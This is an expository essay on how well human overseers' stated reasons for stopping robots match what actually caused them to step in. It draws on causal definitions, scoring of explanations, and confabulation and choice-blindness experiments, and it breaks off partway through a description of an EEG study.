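# Made-up reasons for human corrections: how far overseers' explanations match what made them step in, and what that means for agents trained on them

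## Corrections, their causes and the reasons given for them

People often supervise robots and software agents that are still learning. A supervisor who sees something going wrong can stop the agent, take over its controls or undo what it did, and engineers can then use the correction to train it. They can also ask why the supervisor stepped in, and train on the answer. But people sometimes attribute their own behaviour to things that did not cause it. Psychologists have gathered evidence of this since at least the 1970s and still disagree about how common it is.

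An overseer is a person who watches an agent act and can stop or correct it. Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying a tall stack of crates through a warehouse, and its overseer presses the stop button. Five things were unusual: the robot had taken a corner fast, the stack was leaning, the floor was wet in one place, a colleague was kneeling a few metres ahead, and a wheel bearing had begun to grind. When her manager asks why she stopped the robot, she says, "It was going too fast." This is her stated reason, meaning the explanation an overseer gives for intervening when asked afterwards.

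The stop is an intervention, which means stopping, overriding or correcting an agent. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how robots can learn from human takeovers, splits interventions into two parts. A gating function gives the probability that the person steps in, given the last few moments, and a separate policy picks the corrective action once they have. Someone who grabs a robot arm and steers it both decides to step in and chooses the correction, while the warehouse overseer decides only whether to step in. "Why did you stop it?" is therefore a question about what led to that decision.

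With five unusual features there are 31 combinations that might have prompted the stop, and the stop fits all of them. A fuller correction does not necessarily help. When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, as Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out, the drag also takes the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. A learning algorithm can fit the drag and still come out with the wrong preference. In one of their tests a cup, which the arm did not need to avoid, stood beside a laptop, which it did. From corrections to the arm's path, none of the models they tried tied the cost to the laptop. All of them marked the area where the two objects had stood. (Ngui and her co-authors generated the corrections themselves, so the result is about the ambiguity of the signal and tells us little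 about how ordinary users behave.)

Some training pipelines accept this ambiguity. They replay the human's correction as one more demonstration, as *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) notes, and ask for no reason. A verbal explanation could narrow the possibilities more quickly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, gives the example of a user who tells a robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, which identifies both the object that matters and the harm to avoid. Its method uses a language model to turn such sentences into changes in the robot's list of relevant features. The underlying probabilistic model assumes that the user's words depend on the features the user really cares about and on those the robot already tracks. That is a fair assumption about people who know what made them step in. But if a user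 says "too fast" when something else prompted the correction, the explanation narrows the 31 possibilities to the wrong one.

### What counts as a cause

To call a stated reason wrong, one has to say what a right one would have been. Describe the scene by features 1 to *n* with values *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and give each feature a normal value, the one it has when work is running as usual. Let *I*(*x*) = 1 if the overseer intervenes in scene *x* and 0 if she does not. Then feature *j* is a cause of the intervention if

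*I*(*x*) = 1, and *I*(*x* with *x*ⱼ at its normal value) = 0.

That is, a feature caused her intervention if she intervened and would not have done so had that feature been normal. This is close to the "but-for" test in law, which is the starting point for the formal theory in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Halpern's version lets the feature take any other value. Requiring the normal value is stricter, which is useful because a robot at zero speed never needs stopping, so under Halpern's version speed would be a cause of nearly every intervention on record.

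When one feature goes back to normal, whatever depends on it changes too. If the robot slows down, for example, the stack may stop leaning. The robot's speed and the leaning stack can therefore both be causes of the same stop, and an overseer who mentions either has given a true reason.

The grinding bearing raises a different problem if the robot has cameras but no microphone, because the overseer can hear the noise and the robot cannot. The noise is then a hidden cue, meaning something the overseer perceives and reacts to but the agent cannot observe. If the noise caused the stop, even an honest answer refers to something missing from the robot's data, and a learning algorithm that gets only the stop can link it only to features the robot did record.

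The definition breaks down when two features would each have been enough. Suppose the overseer would have stopped the robot for the leaning stack alone, and also for the kneeling colleague alone. If either were put back to normal, she would still press the button, so under the definition neither is a cause and any reason she gives is false. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match would each have started. Under his modified definition, the two together are the cause and each is only part of it, whereas the earlier versions called each one a cause. The choice between these versions matters little for judging an overseer's answer, as long as both features count as reasons she could truthfully give.

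A similar-looking case needs the opposite treatment. Suppose her hand was already moving to the button because of the stack when she noticed her colleague on the floor. Without the stack, she would have stopped the robot for the colleague half a second later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, last revised 2024) calls this preemption, where one process produces the effect and cuts the other off. In Halpern's example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. The first rock to arrive breaks it, and the second would have broken it otherwise. His definition counts only the first throw as a cause. By that definition, the stack caused the stop and the colleague did not, although the colleague is a more appealing explanation.

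Overseers are also inconsistent, and the same one may let the same leaning stack go by on a busy afternoon. The philosopher David Lewis, whose work the encyclopedia entry mostly follows, amended his account to allow for chance. In the amended version, an effect depends on an event if, without the event, the chance of the effect would have been much lower than it was. For overseers, a cause is a feature whose return to normal would have made the stop much less likely, and someone has to decide how large a drop counts.

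### Scoring an answer

Let *S* be the set of features the overseer names and *C* the set of causes. Two fractions compare them:

precision = |*S* ∩ *C*| / |*S*|

recall = |*S* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

Precision is the share of the features the overseer named that were causes of her correction, and recall is the share of the causes that she named. The mismatch rate is 1 minus precision, which is the share of named features that were not causes.

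If the overseer says that the robot was going too fast and that the floor was wet, but only the speed was a cause, precision is 1/2, the mismatch rate is 1/2, and recall is 1. If she mentions only the speed, but the speed and the grinding bearing were both necessary causes, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. Training on the first answer makes the robot needlessly cautious about wet floors, while training on the second teaches it a real cause but omits the bearing.

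An overseer who says "I don't know" leaves *S* empty, so her answer adds nothing to the mismatch rate, while one who lists all five features gets perfect recall. Mismatch rates from different experiments are also hard to compare without knowing how often a person naming a feature at random would be wrong. That would be 80% of the time if one feature in five was the cause, but a third of the time if two in three were.

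The wording of an explanation also matters. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* lists three faults in a robot's set of features: relevant ones can be missing, irrelevant ones can be present, or a feature can be at the wrong level of abstraction, such as "laptop" where the user meant all electronics. In an overseer's answer, recall detects the first fault and precision the second, but neither detects the third. Somebody has to decide whether "too close to people" matches a colleague kneeling three metres away, and whether "it looked unsafe" refers to anything specific.

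### How an answer goes wrong

A low score can arise in several ways. The overseer may give an incomplete answer, mentioning the speed, which was a cause, but not the bearing. She may misremember, if she knew at the time that the stack alarmed her but later in the shift confused this stop with another. She may be insincere, telling her manager it was the speed because that sounds more professional than saying the robot startled her. Or she may confabulate, which means sincerely giving an explanation that is false or has no proper grounds, without being aware of it. The remedies differ. A follow-up question can fill out an incomplete answer, asking sooner helps memory, and an insincere overseer may speak freely once her answer has no consequences. None of these seems likely to help much with confabulation, since the overseer never had the information.

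*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) characterizes confabulation by poor grounding rather than falsehood, because a person with no evidence can still be right by accident. A confabulated reason can therefore have a precision of 1. The mismatch rate is only a rough guide to how much people confabulate, since it misses confabulated reasons that happen to be true and includes lies.

In an example Bortolotti bases on a well-known 1977 experiment, three shoppers each take the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and explain that it was the brightest. Sylvia really did think it was the brightest, so she gives her real reason even though she is mistaken about the stockings. Roberto took the pair because of its position, so he confabulates. Swati also took it because of its position, but she hears the question as a request for a justification and offers a sensible reason for buying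 stockings.

Suppose a warehouse overseer, Sylvia, sees glare on the concrete, takes it for water and stops the robot. Her explanation, "The floor was wet", accurately describes her thinking but counts as a mismatch when compared with the actual scene, where the floor was dry. Another overseer, Swati, explains a stop by saying that robots should not corner at speed near people. She has given a rule, but what prompted her to step in remains unclear. The question "Why did you stop it?" can be understood as a request for either the cause of the stop or a justification for it.

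People in Roberto's position don't say that they don't know because, according to Bortolotti, they are unaware that they don't know. Sometimes they don't have access to the information. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the paper behind the stocking example, argued that people can be unaware of a stimulus that influenced them, or aware of the stimulus but unaware that it had any effect. In other cases, Bortolotti adds, a person has the information but resists it because it conflicts with how they see themselves, or dismisses it as too odd to be the explanation. An overseer might accept that the bearing was grinding but still find it absurd that a noise made her press the button.

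Rationalization overlaps with confabulation. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defines it as starting from an act already performed and making up the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational. For example, a man who has shot someone concludes, from having shot, that the other man was a threat. An explanation is a confabulation if it is sincere but has no grounds, whereas rationalization is a process that can happen without anyone asking a question. Some confabulations don't rationalize anything. Bortolotti describes a patient with memory loss who says he has been married for four months when it has been thirty years, which doesn't explain any act. A published reply to Cushman, *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020), objects that his definition does not capture the paradigmatic form of rationalization. That may be true in general, but his definition fits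 interventions, where the act always comes before the explanation.

Cushman stresses that people often come to hold the beliefs they have made up. He cites an experiment that tricked participants into thinking they had chosen subliminally between two holiday destinations; those who thought they had picked Greece came to like Greece more. An overseer who stops a robot by reflex and attributes the stop to its speed may start watching its speed. Speed could then be the real reason for a later stop, so each explanation needs to be scored against the particular stop it was given for.

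### How anyone can know the cause

Nobody can calculate these fractions in ordinary operation, because nobody knows *C*. The overseer saw the scene only once. To find out whether she would have let the robot pass with a steady stack, someone would have to rerun the scene with only the stack changed, after she had forgotten the first run. Her own explanation is the most direct evidence, but its accuracy is in question. Researchers get around this in three ways.

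An experimenter can plant the cause by building a situation in which only one feature could explain the choice, or in which the reason people give cannot be right. Ngui and her co-authors apply a similar logic to robots. They replay the arm's motion unchanged while a person rearranges the objects until the motion is acceptable, so only the moved object can explain the edit. Planting the cause gives the firmest knowledge of the three methods, but it requires artificial scenes. It also often identifies the cause only for a group. If shoppers favour the item on the right, position must have influenced some of them, but that does not show that it influenced a particular shopper who gives softness as the reason.

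Researchers can also estimate the cause from many decisions, without asking anyone. In one form of this, which psychologists call policy capturing, they estimate statistically how much weight a person gave each cue. Teegavarapu and colleagues do something similar with about 200,000 recorded steps from eight people who supervised a simulated robot through three manipulation tasks. Some earlier models assumed that overseers react to a poor action at the moment it happens. To test this, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how good each action was and how promising each state was. The robot's current action was about equally good whether or not people were taking over, but before takeovers its prospects had levelled off or fallen over several steps. In their model, the overseer steps in with probability α if progress over the last *k* steps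 is below a threshold δ, and with probability β otherwise. The model ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people did. However, they had tuned *k* and δ on human data, and six algorithms and eight people are a small sample for checking the model.

An estimate like this describes what generally makes such overseers step in, which Halpern calls type causality. It may not explain the particular stop that a stated reason is about, because people sometimes depart from their habits. It also can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. If fast robots in this warehouse always have leaning stacks, no number of recorded stops will show whether overseers are reacting to the speed or the stacks.

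The remaining way is to check the overseer's answer against a record that does not depend on their memory, such as a speed log or camera footage. If the log shows the robot cornering at its usual speed, speed was not a cause, since a feature at its normal value cannot be one. If the log shows the robot going fast, speed may still have made no difference to the overseer's decision. A mismatch rate based only on records will therefore tend to be too low, because some false reasons are consistent with the record.

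## The 1977 stocking experiment and the dispute it began

The best-known experiment comparing stated reasons with a known cause came about by accident. Nisbett and Wilson, then psychologists at the University of Michigan, were running what passers-by took to be consumer surveys, and had tried to sway people's judgments of clothing through its smell. This failed, but they noticed that the position of the garments affected the judgments. In one study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in another, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Each person said which item was the best quality and then why they had chosen it.

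In both studies people tended to choose items towards the right-hand end of the row. They picked the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining a choice. When interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected it, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad.

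The 1977 paper gives only this rough ratio. Wilson and Nisbett's fuller account, published in 1978, gives the four pairs' shares of the choices as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, from left to right. If position had made no difference, each pair would have drawn about a quarter of the choices. The two pairs on the right drew 6 and 15 percentage points more than that, so position changed the choice of at least 21% of the shoppers, or about 11 of the 52. It may have changed many more, but the shares alone can't show this, and chance can shift them a good deal in a sample of 52.

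Anyone who said they chose a pair for its better quality was wrong about the stockings, but may still have given their real reason, like Sylvia in Bortolotti's version of the story. Much of the later dispute concerns this difference between being wrong about the stockings and being wrong about one's own reasons.

In another of the paper's experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring particular answers to mind later. A student who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, was more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of such answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but when the experimenters asked why they had given each answer, they almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they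 liked the box. Some of these explanations may have been correct. If 10% would have given the answer anyway, about half of those who gave it would have done so without the word pair.

People also named things that had made no difference. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some while a power saw ran in the corridor and some with the picture out of focus. Neither the noise nor the poor focus had a detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard the noise said it had lowered at least one rating. Only 27% of those who saw the film out of focus blamed the focus.

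These figures are not estimates of how often people get their reasons wrong. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose the situations largely because they expected participants to be mistaken. They also say their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They concede that a factor they had not planted may often have influenced participants more than the one they had planted, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

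### Naming the plausible cause

Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people say what influenced them, they judge how plausible it is that this kind of thing would produce this kind of response, rather than consulting a memory of how the influence worked. They base this judgment on ideas they largely share with other people. Some of these ideas are explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light changed. Others are looser assumptions about what makes people happy or angry. In one of their examples, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why anyone enjoys parties, and the only private knowledge he needs is that his worst enemies were not there.

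On Nisbett and Wilson's account, people give the right reason when the real cause is plausible, they notice it, and there are few plausible alternatives. If a stranger hits you and you say that is why you dislike him, you are right, but anyone who saw it happen could give the same reason. They say only that people "may" arrive at their answers by relying on theories about which causes are plausible. They are less cautious about correct answers, which they attribute to a theory that happened to fit rather than to direct access to one's own mind.

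Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things in the file or the instructions: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The participants judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, and then said how each feature had influenced each judgment. Observers who never saw the file said how features of this sort would affect such judgments. The researchers measured a feature's actual effect as the difference between the average judgments of participants whose file or instructions included it and those whose did not.

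| Judgment | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were very accurate on the intelligence judgment, where people widely share ideas about what should count as a sign of intelligence. Observers were also very accurate, and their guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. On the other three judgments, the participants' reports were close to useless, and the observers did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were drawing on the same shared theories.

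If they are right, mistakes should follow a pattern. People should overlook causes that make poor explanations, such as the order in which they saw things, the tone of someone's voice, an event that failed to happen, or a trivial cause of something important. In their place they should name respectable reasons. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. However Latané and Darley phrased the question, participants denied that the others had influenced them. A victim's plight, or one's own ability to help, is a respectable thing to act on, and the number of other people in the room is not. (Here people also have an obvious motive for the denial, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge.)

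Suppose a warehouse robot normally beeps before it turns, and its overseer stops it because this time it did not beep. Asked why, she would probably say that it was going too fast or that the stack was leaning. Her colleagues would probably say the same, because they have much the same ideas about what makes a robot dangerous. Taking the most common answer from ten overseers would then repeat the mistake with more confidence.

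Being asked for reasons may also change later judgments. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that when people analyse why they like something, their preferences may change because they focus on features that seem plausible causes, even if these mattered little before, and overlook features that had mattered a lot.

### Five features and an unfalsifiable thesis

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in the same journal in 1978, arguing that Nisbett and his colleagues had used unsuitable statistical tests. When they reanalyzed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to their reasoning. The correlations in the table are also very imprecise, because each compares averages for only five features. By the standard formula, the 95% interval around the 0.14 for sympathy runs from about −0.85 to 0.91, and the interval around the 0.94 for intelligence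 starts at about 0.34. The contrast between the two, on which the whole argument rests, is therefore uncertain.

Smith and Miller also objected that no evidence could count against the thesis. If a wrong answer shows that people lack access to their reasons, and a right one shows only that their theory happened to fit, then no answer could show that they had access. But Nisbett and Wilson did propose testing whether people explain their own behaviour better than an observer can from a general description. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) cites three later studies, published in 1981, 1987 and 1989, in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. These results are evidence against the strong claim that participants never know more than observers, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that people often fill the gaps in their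 self-knowledge with plausible theories.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, doubt that the comparison with observers works and argue that it confounds the tests. For example, if an applicant's grades did raise participants' opinion of her intelligence, a person with perfect self-knowledge and a person with a good theory would both say so, and their agreement would not show how either of them knew. Adair and Spinner also argue that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, which are cues in an experiment that suggest to participants what they are expected to say. The film study is vulnerable to this criticism because the experimenter apologized for the poor viewing conditions before asking whether they had mattered.

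### What people can remember

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offered a model of which reports to trust. People can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory, but a few seconds of other mental work can erase it. They then have to retrieve it from long-term memory, which is less reliable. If they never attended to the information, they can only infer it. Reports are therefore more trustworthy when people give them at once, about something they had in mind, in reply to a question that asks them to remember it.

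They argue that many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked poor questions by that standard. In one, experimenters told participants that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why they thought that was. A typical answer was that the person had built radios as a teenager and perhaps got used to shocks. Such a question doesn't tell people to search their memory, and coming up with a likely explanation is easier. Other questions asked for something participants could not have remembered. For example, a woman who read that the applicant had spilled coffee never read the version without the spill, so she could not remember what difference it made.

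This seems right as a criticism of the claim that people have no access to their thinking, but it is much less reassuring about stated reasons. An overseer has no memory of the scene without the leaning stack either, so she has to infer an answer to "Why did you stop it?" She may, however, be able to remember what she was looking at when she reached for the button.

Ericsson and Simon have good evidence that reports can be accurate in the right conditions. In one experiment, people sorting cards gave a reason for each placement, and the reason fitted the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But these people were deliberately applying a rule they could put into words, which is the easiest case. Ericsson and Simon themselves say that people report less about processes that practice has made automatic. An experienced overseer who stops a robot almost by reflex may have less to report than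 a beginner who thinks it over.

Both sides discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, whose results partly support each. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swaying, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the swaying cord, even under persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention it, while people who saw the solution all at once did not. This is what one would expect if the hint had passed through short-term memory too briefly to leave a trace. But some people had first seen a different hint, a weight twirled on a cord, which Maier had shown to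 be useless. All of them credited it and denied that the swaying cord had helped. Forgetting explains why they left out the real cause, but they named the wrong one because of a theory about what ought to help.

The part of the reply about delay does not fit the stocking study well, because the interviewers asked shoppers for their reasons when they announced their choice. If Ericsson and Simon's model applies here, it must be because the shoppers were attending to the fabric and never to the stockings' position.

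### Was position a cause?

Newell and Shanks doubt that the shoppers were wrong about their own reasons. They distinguish a proximal cause, the information that triggers a decision at the moment of choice, from a distal cause, an earlier one that led to it. If your mother told you as a child that spinach is full of iron, and you now order it because you think it is healthy, your belief is the proximal cause and her advice is a distal one. You can give your reason correctly even if you have forgotten her advice.

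Smith and Miller applied this idea to the stockings, and Newell and Shanks later developed it. People usually inspected the pairs one at a time from left to right, as Wilson and Nisbett later confirmed. A shopper who compares each new pair with the previous one, and prefers the new one as long as it is no worse, will end up with the rightmost because the pairs are identical. She judges quality at every step, so quality is a fair description of her reason. Position matters only because it determines the order in which she looks. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats on four successive days and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice.

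If every shopper had followed the rule as it stands, all of them would have taken the rightmost pair, but some took the leftmost. In a looser version that fits better, each shopper keeps a current favourite, compares each new pair with it, and is equally likely to prefer either. The last pair has to be preferred in one comparison and the first in three, so their chances are 1/2 and 1/8. This four-to-one ratio is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found, and it requires no preference for the right-hand side. From left to right, the looser rule predicts 12.5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%, against the 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% in the 1978 account. With only 52 shoppers, gaps of that size could easily be chance, though other rules might fit as well.

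Even if the shoppers chose this way, position was still a cause in the sense that matters for scoring a stated reason. A shopper who took the last pair might well have taken another if someone had rearranged the row. Position affected the choice through the order of inspection, much as a robot's speed can make its stack lean and so lead to a stop. Newell and Shanks show that the shoppers may have correctly reported the immediate cause of their choice and missed the earlier one. Their answers were still misleading in one respect, because a shopper who called a pair sheerer was reporting a difference where there was a tie.

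*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking case, makes a related distinction. It argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself, and introspection with reasoning or looking back. Someone could know how she was deciding without knowing what had set the decision going. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but an engineer who wants to know which feature of the scene made an overseer stop the robot is asking about the causes.

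Newell and Shanks also draw the much broader conclusion that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they review. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness have limited the evidence, but think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence that exists. Sher and Winkielman also argue that, because of how the mind is organized, what influences people and what they can report are likely to differ sometimes.

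### Later evidence

Wilson and Nisbett again described people's reports as highly inaccurate in their 1978 account of four experiments, but this adds little independent support because the account is a more detailed description of the original experiments. The nightgown study is a partial check within the original work. It used a much larger sample and garments that really did differ, and people again favored those on the right, though less strongly than with the stockings.

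People's explanations look more accurate when researchers ask about each decision as it is made. In a 2006 experiment by David Lagnado and colleagues, which Newell and Shanks describe, people learned to make predictions from several cues and rated each time how much they had relied on each cue. Their ratings agreed well with the weights the researchers estimated from the predictions, and in a further experiment, giving the ratings did not affect how accurately people predicted. In more recent studies of how people weigh the features of homes and films, people also often knew their reasons.

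The people making predictions in these tasks could respond to real differences between the cues, whereas the shoppers had four identical products and a question that assumed one was better. This may matter more than the difference in timing. Any difference the shoppers named was bound to be false, so the study shows what people say when there is no good reason to find. An overseer who stops a robot heading straight for a colleague has a good reason. An overseer's situation is closer to the shoppers' when the stop is borderline, with nothing clearly wrong about the robot and a manager who still expects an explanation. The stocking study also leaves open whether a given shopper was reporting her real thinking. Experimenters can reduce this difficulty by secretly swapping the item a person chose for one she rejected and asking her to explain the choice she did not make.

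## Choice blindness: explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to get people to explain choices they had not made. They told 120 participants that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness, and showed each one 15 pairs of greyscale photographs of women. An experimenter held up each pair, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On three of the 15 trials, he had hidden a card showing the opposite face behind each photograph. He slid over the hidden card instead, covering the original with his sleeve, so the participant picked up a picture of the face they had rejected. The experimenter asked why they had chosen it. He also asked for reasons on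 three ordinary trials.

The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 went through 354 swaps, and in 46 of these (13%) they gave some sign at the time that something was wrong. An interviewer later asked everyone increasingly specific questions, then described the swaps and asked whether they had noticed any. Those who said yes picked out the pictures they suspected. Even counting correct picks by people who also suspected genuine pictures, participants had noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. The researchers named this choice blindness, meaning that people fail to report the swap and often go on to explain why they chose the option they had rejected.

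Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. The share of swaps they noticed did not differ significantly between two seconds and five. People with no time limit noticed more, but even those of them who saw pairs of dissimilar faces reported no more than 27% of the swaps. Inattention does not seem to explain the result, because eye tracking in an earlier computer version showed that people looked at the pictures both while choosing and while explaining. When the interviewer described an experiment with swapped faces to those who had noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would have caught the swap.

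### Reasons for the wrong face

Johansson and his co-authors asked independent raters to assess people's explanations without knowing which ones followed a swap. The raters found no difference in the signs one would expect when people explain a choice they did not make: saying "I don't know" more often, saying less, laughing nervously and sounding vaguer. The average explanation was 33 characters long for a real choice and 38 for a swapped one, and both kinds scored near the middle of five-point scales for emotional engagement, detail and certainty. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

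Some remarks show which face the speaker had in mind. In the researchers' illustration, someone picks a photo of a blonde woman, receives one of a dark-haired woman, and says they chose her for her dark hair. Dark hair cannot have caused that choice, so the explanation has a precision of zero. People also made the opposite kind of remark, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn face says they chose her because she smiled. The woman they originally chose was the one smiling, so this is a true reason. But many explanations mentioned eyes, a nose or a kind expression, which could fit either picture. Someone who says "nice eyes" about the wrong face may have chosen the right one for its eyes. The proportion of swaps that people accept is therefore not a mismatch rate, even for the swapped trials.

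Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, searched harder for differences, using explanations from 80 new participants, who had noticed 27.5% of the swaps. The experimenter only took down some participants' answers, which averaged 20 words. With others he nodded and asked what else they had thought of, for up to a minute, and their answers averaged 97 words. The researchers then compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 of swapped ones. They counted words of many types and used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that treats texts as similar when their words tend to occur in similar contexts, but found very few differences. One participant said of a swapped face that she looked kind and resembled a good friend.

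In their 2005 paper, Johansson, Hall and their colleagues raise the possibility that this result casts doubt on ordinary explanations too. People's reasons for a swapped choice could not have come from a memory of preferring that face. If their reasons for real choices look just the same, perhaps they made those up too, and confabulation is normal while truthful explanation has to be argued for. The researchers call this a radical reading. It assumes that explanations that look alike have the same source, which is doubtful. An overseer who stopped a robot for its speed and another who wrongly believes that was her reason will both say, "It was going too fast." The experiment also made the explanations more alike than they might otherwise have been, because every participant was holding a photograph when asked to explain the choice. Describing what is attractive about the face in the photograph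 is a reasonable answer whether or not the participant chose it.

Choice blindness experiments also can't show how often ordinary explanations are wrong. A swap gives people false evidence about what they chose, from someone they have no reason to distrust, and most choices involve no such deception. On the unswapped trials, the researchers didn't know why people preferred one face to the other, so they couldn't tell whether the explanations were right.

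A swap does show that a person can build a fluent explanation from the outcome they are shown, without drawing on the decision itself. For overseers, this matters most when someone asks for their reasons later and uses a record to prompt them. Suppose the warehouse manager and the overseer review video of yesterday's stops, and the system has attached the wrong clip to one of them. The overseer stopped a robot because its stack was leaning, but the clip shows another robot rolling through a puddle. The experiment suggests that the overseer may say she stopped the robot because the floor was wet.

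### Jam, votes and rule-breaking

The effect is not limited to strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, swapped the jams and teas that people had just said they preferred. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the two products were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. (Researchers have since also swapped the preference labels of people judging the output of language models.)

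The Lund researchers also ran versions with moral and political opinions, in which people defended positions opposite to the ones they had just marked on a survey. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted the political survey for Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In Buenos Aires, trained magicians posing as researchers asked 56 people how far they agreed with 12 political statements. While each person filled in the form, the magician prepared a second one with some answers moved to the opposite side, then switched the two. People justified 131 altered answers and noticed a discrepancy in 53 of them (40%). Forty-eight of the 56 accepted at least one altered answer. Those who noticed a discrepancy assumed it was their own mistake, so none suspected a trick.

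Rieznik and his co-authors also ran the survey online, where about 2,500 people each saw two altered answers. The program moved each answer just across the midpoint, so someone who had strongly agreed now appeared to disagree mildly. Participants asked to correct 45% of the altered answers. They also reported less confidence in altered answers than in their own, even when they left the altered ones uncorrected. The researchers attribute this lower confidence to unconscious detection, but the detection might equally be conscious. They counted people as having noticed a change only if they asked to correct it, and some may have noticed but felt that mild disagreement was close enough. None of the 56 people in the street survey changed their vote, although other experiments have found lasting changes in attitudes after a swap.

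People seem much more likely to notice a swap when they care about the choice or know the options well. In the street survey, the more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice that their answer had been altered. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which people detected almost every change to their answers about their own rule-breaking, such as cheating in an exam. An overseer who had stopped a robot from hitting a colleague is therefore unlikely to accept a record of a different stop as her own. She might accept one more easily if she had stopped several robots that morning for no particular reason.

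### False cues and confidence

One explanation for these differences is that people combine their memory of a decision with evidence from its outcome, and rely more on the outcome when the decision was weak. *People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021) tested this by estimating the strength of each decision from brain activity. Thirty people each did 480 five-second trials. On every trial they saw two overlaid, half-transparent moving images, a face opening and closing its mouth and a turning spiral, and freely chose which one to attend to. A cue then appeared for half a second, showing the image they had supposedly attended to. On three quarters of the trials, the cue matched the image decoded from the person's EEG (electrical activity recorded at the scalp), and on the rest it showed the other image. On half of all trials, including every trial with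 a false cue, participants then said which image they had attended to and how confident they were. They knew that the cue was sometimes false.

The decoding worked because both images faded in and out of visual noise 1.875 times a second, but in opposite phase, so the face was clearest when the spiral was most scrambled. A computer combined the signals from 64 electrodes into one signal *ŷ*, meant to follow the image the person was attending to, and correlated it with the known rhythms of the face (*y*_F) and the spiral (*y*_S):

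*c*_F = corr(*ŷ*, *y*_F)

*c*_S = corr(*ŷ*, *y*_S)

The researchers took the image with the higher average score over the last 1.5 seconds as the one the person had attended to. They used the gap between the scores to measure the evidence behind the decision, and divided the gap by its variance to measure how consistent that evidence was. They had first trained the decoder on 30 trials in which they told the person which image to attend to, and on these it identified the right image 78.1% of the time. Participants reported which image they had attended to but not why, so the experiment concerns whether people know what they decided, which they must know before they can explain it.

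People's reports agreed with the decoder 71% of the time after a matching cue and 57% of the time after an opposite one. After matching cues, confident reports were right more often than unconfident ones (80% against 58%), as is usual. After opposite cues, confident reports were right less often (46% against 66%). With only two images to choose from, every wrong report after an opposite cue agrees with the cue, so in both conditions people were more confident when their report agreed with the cue.

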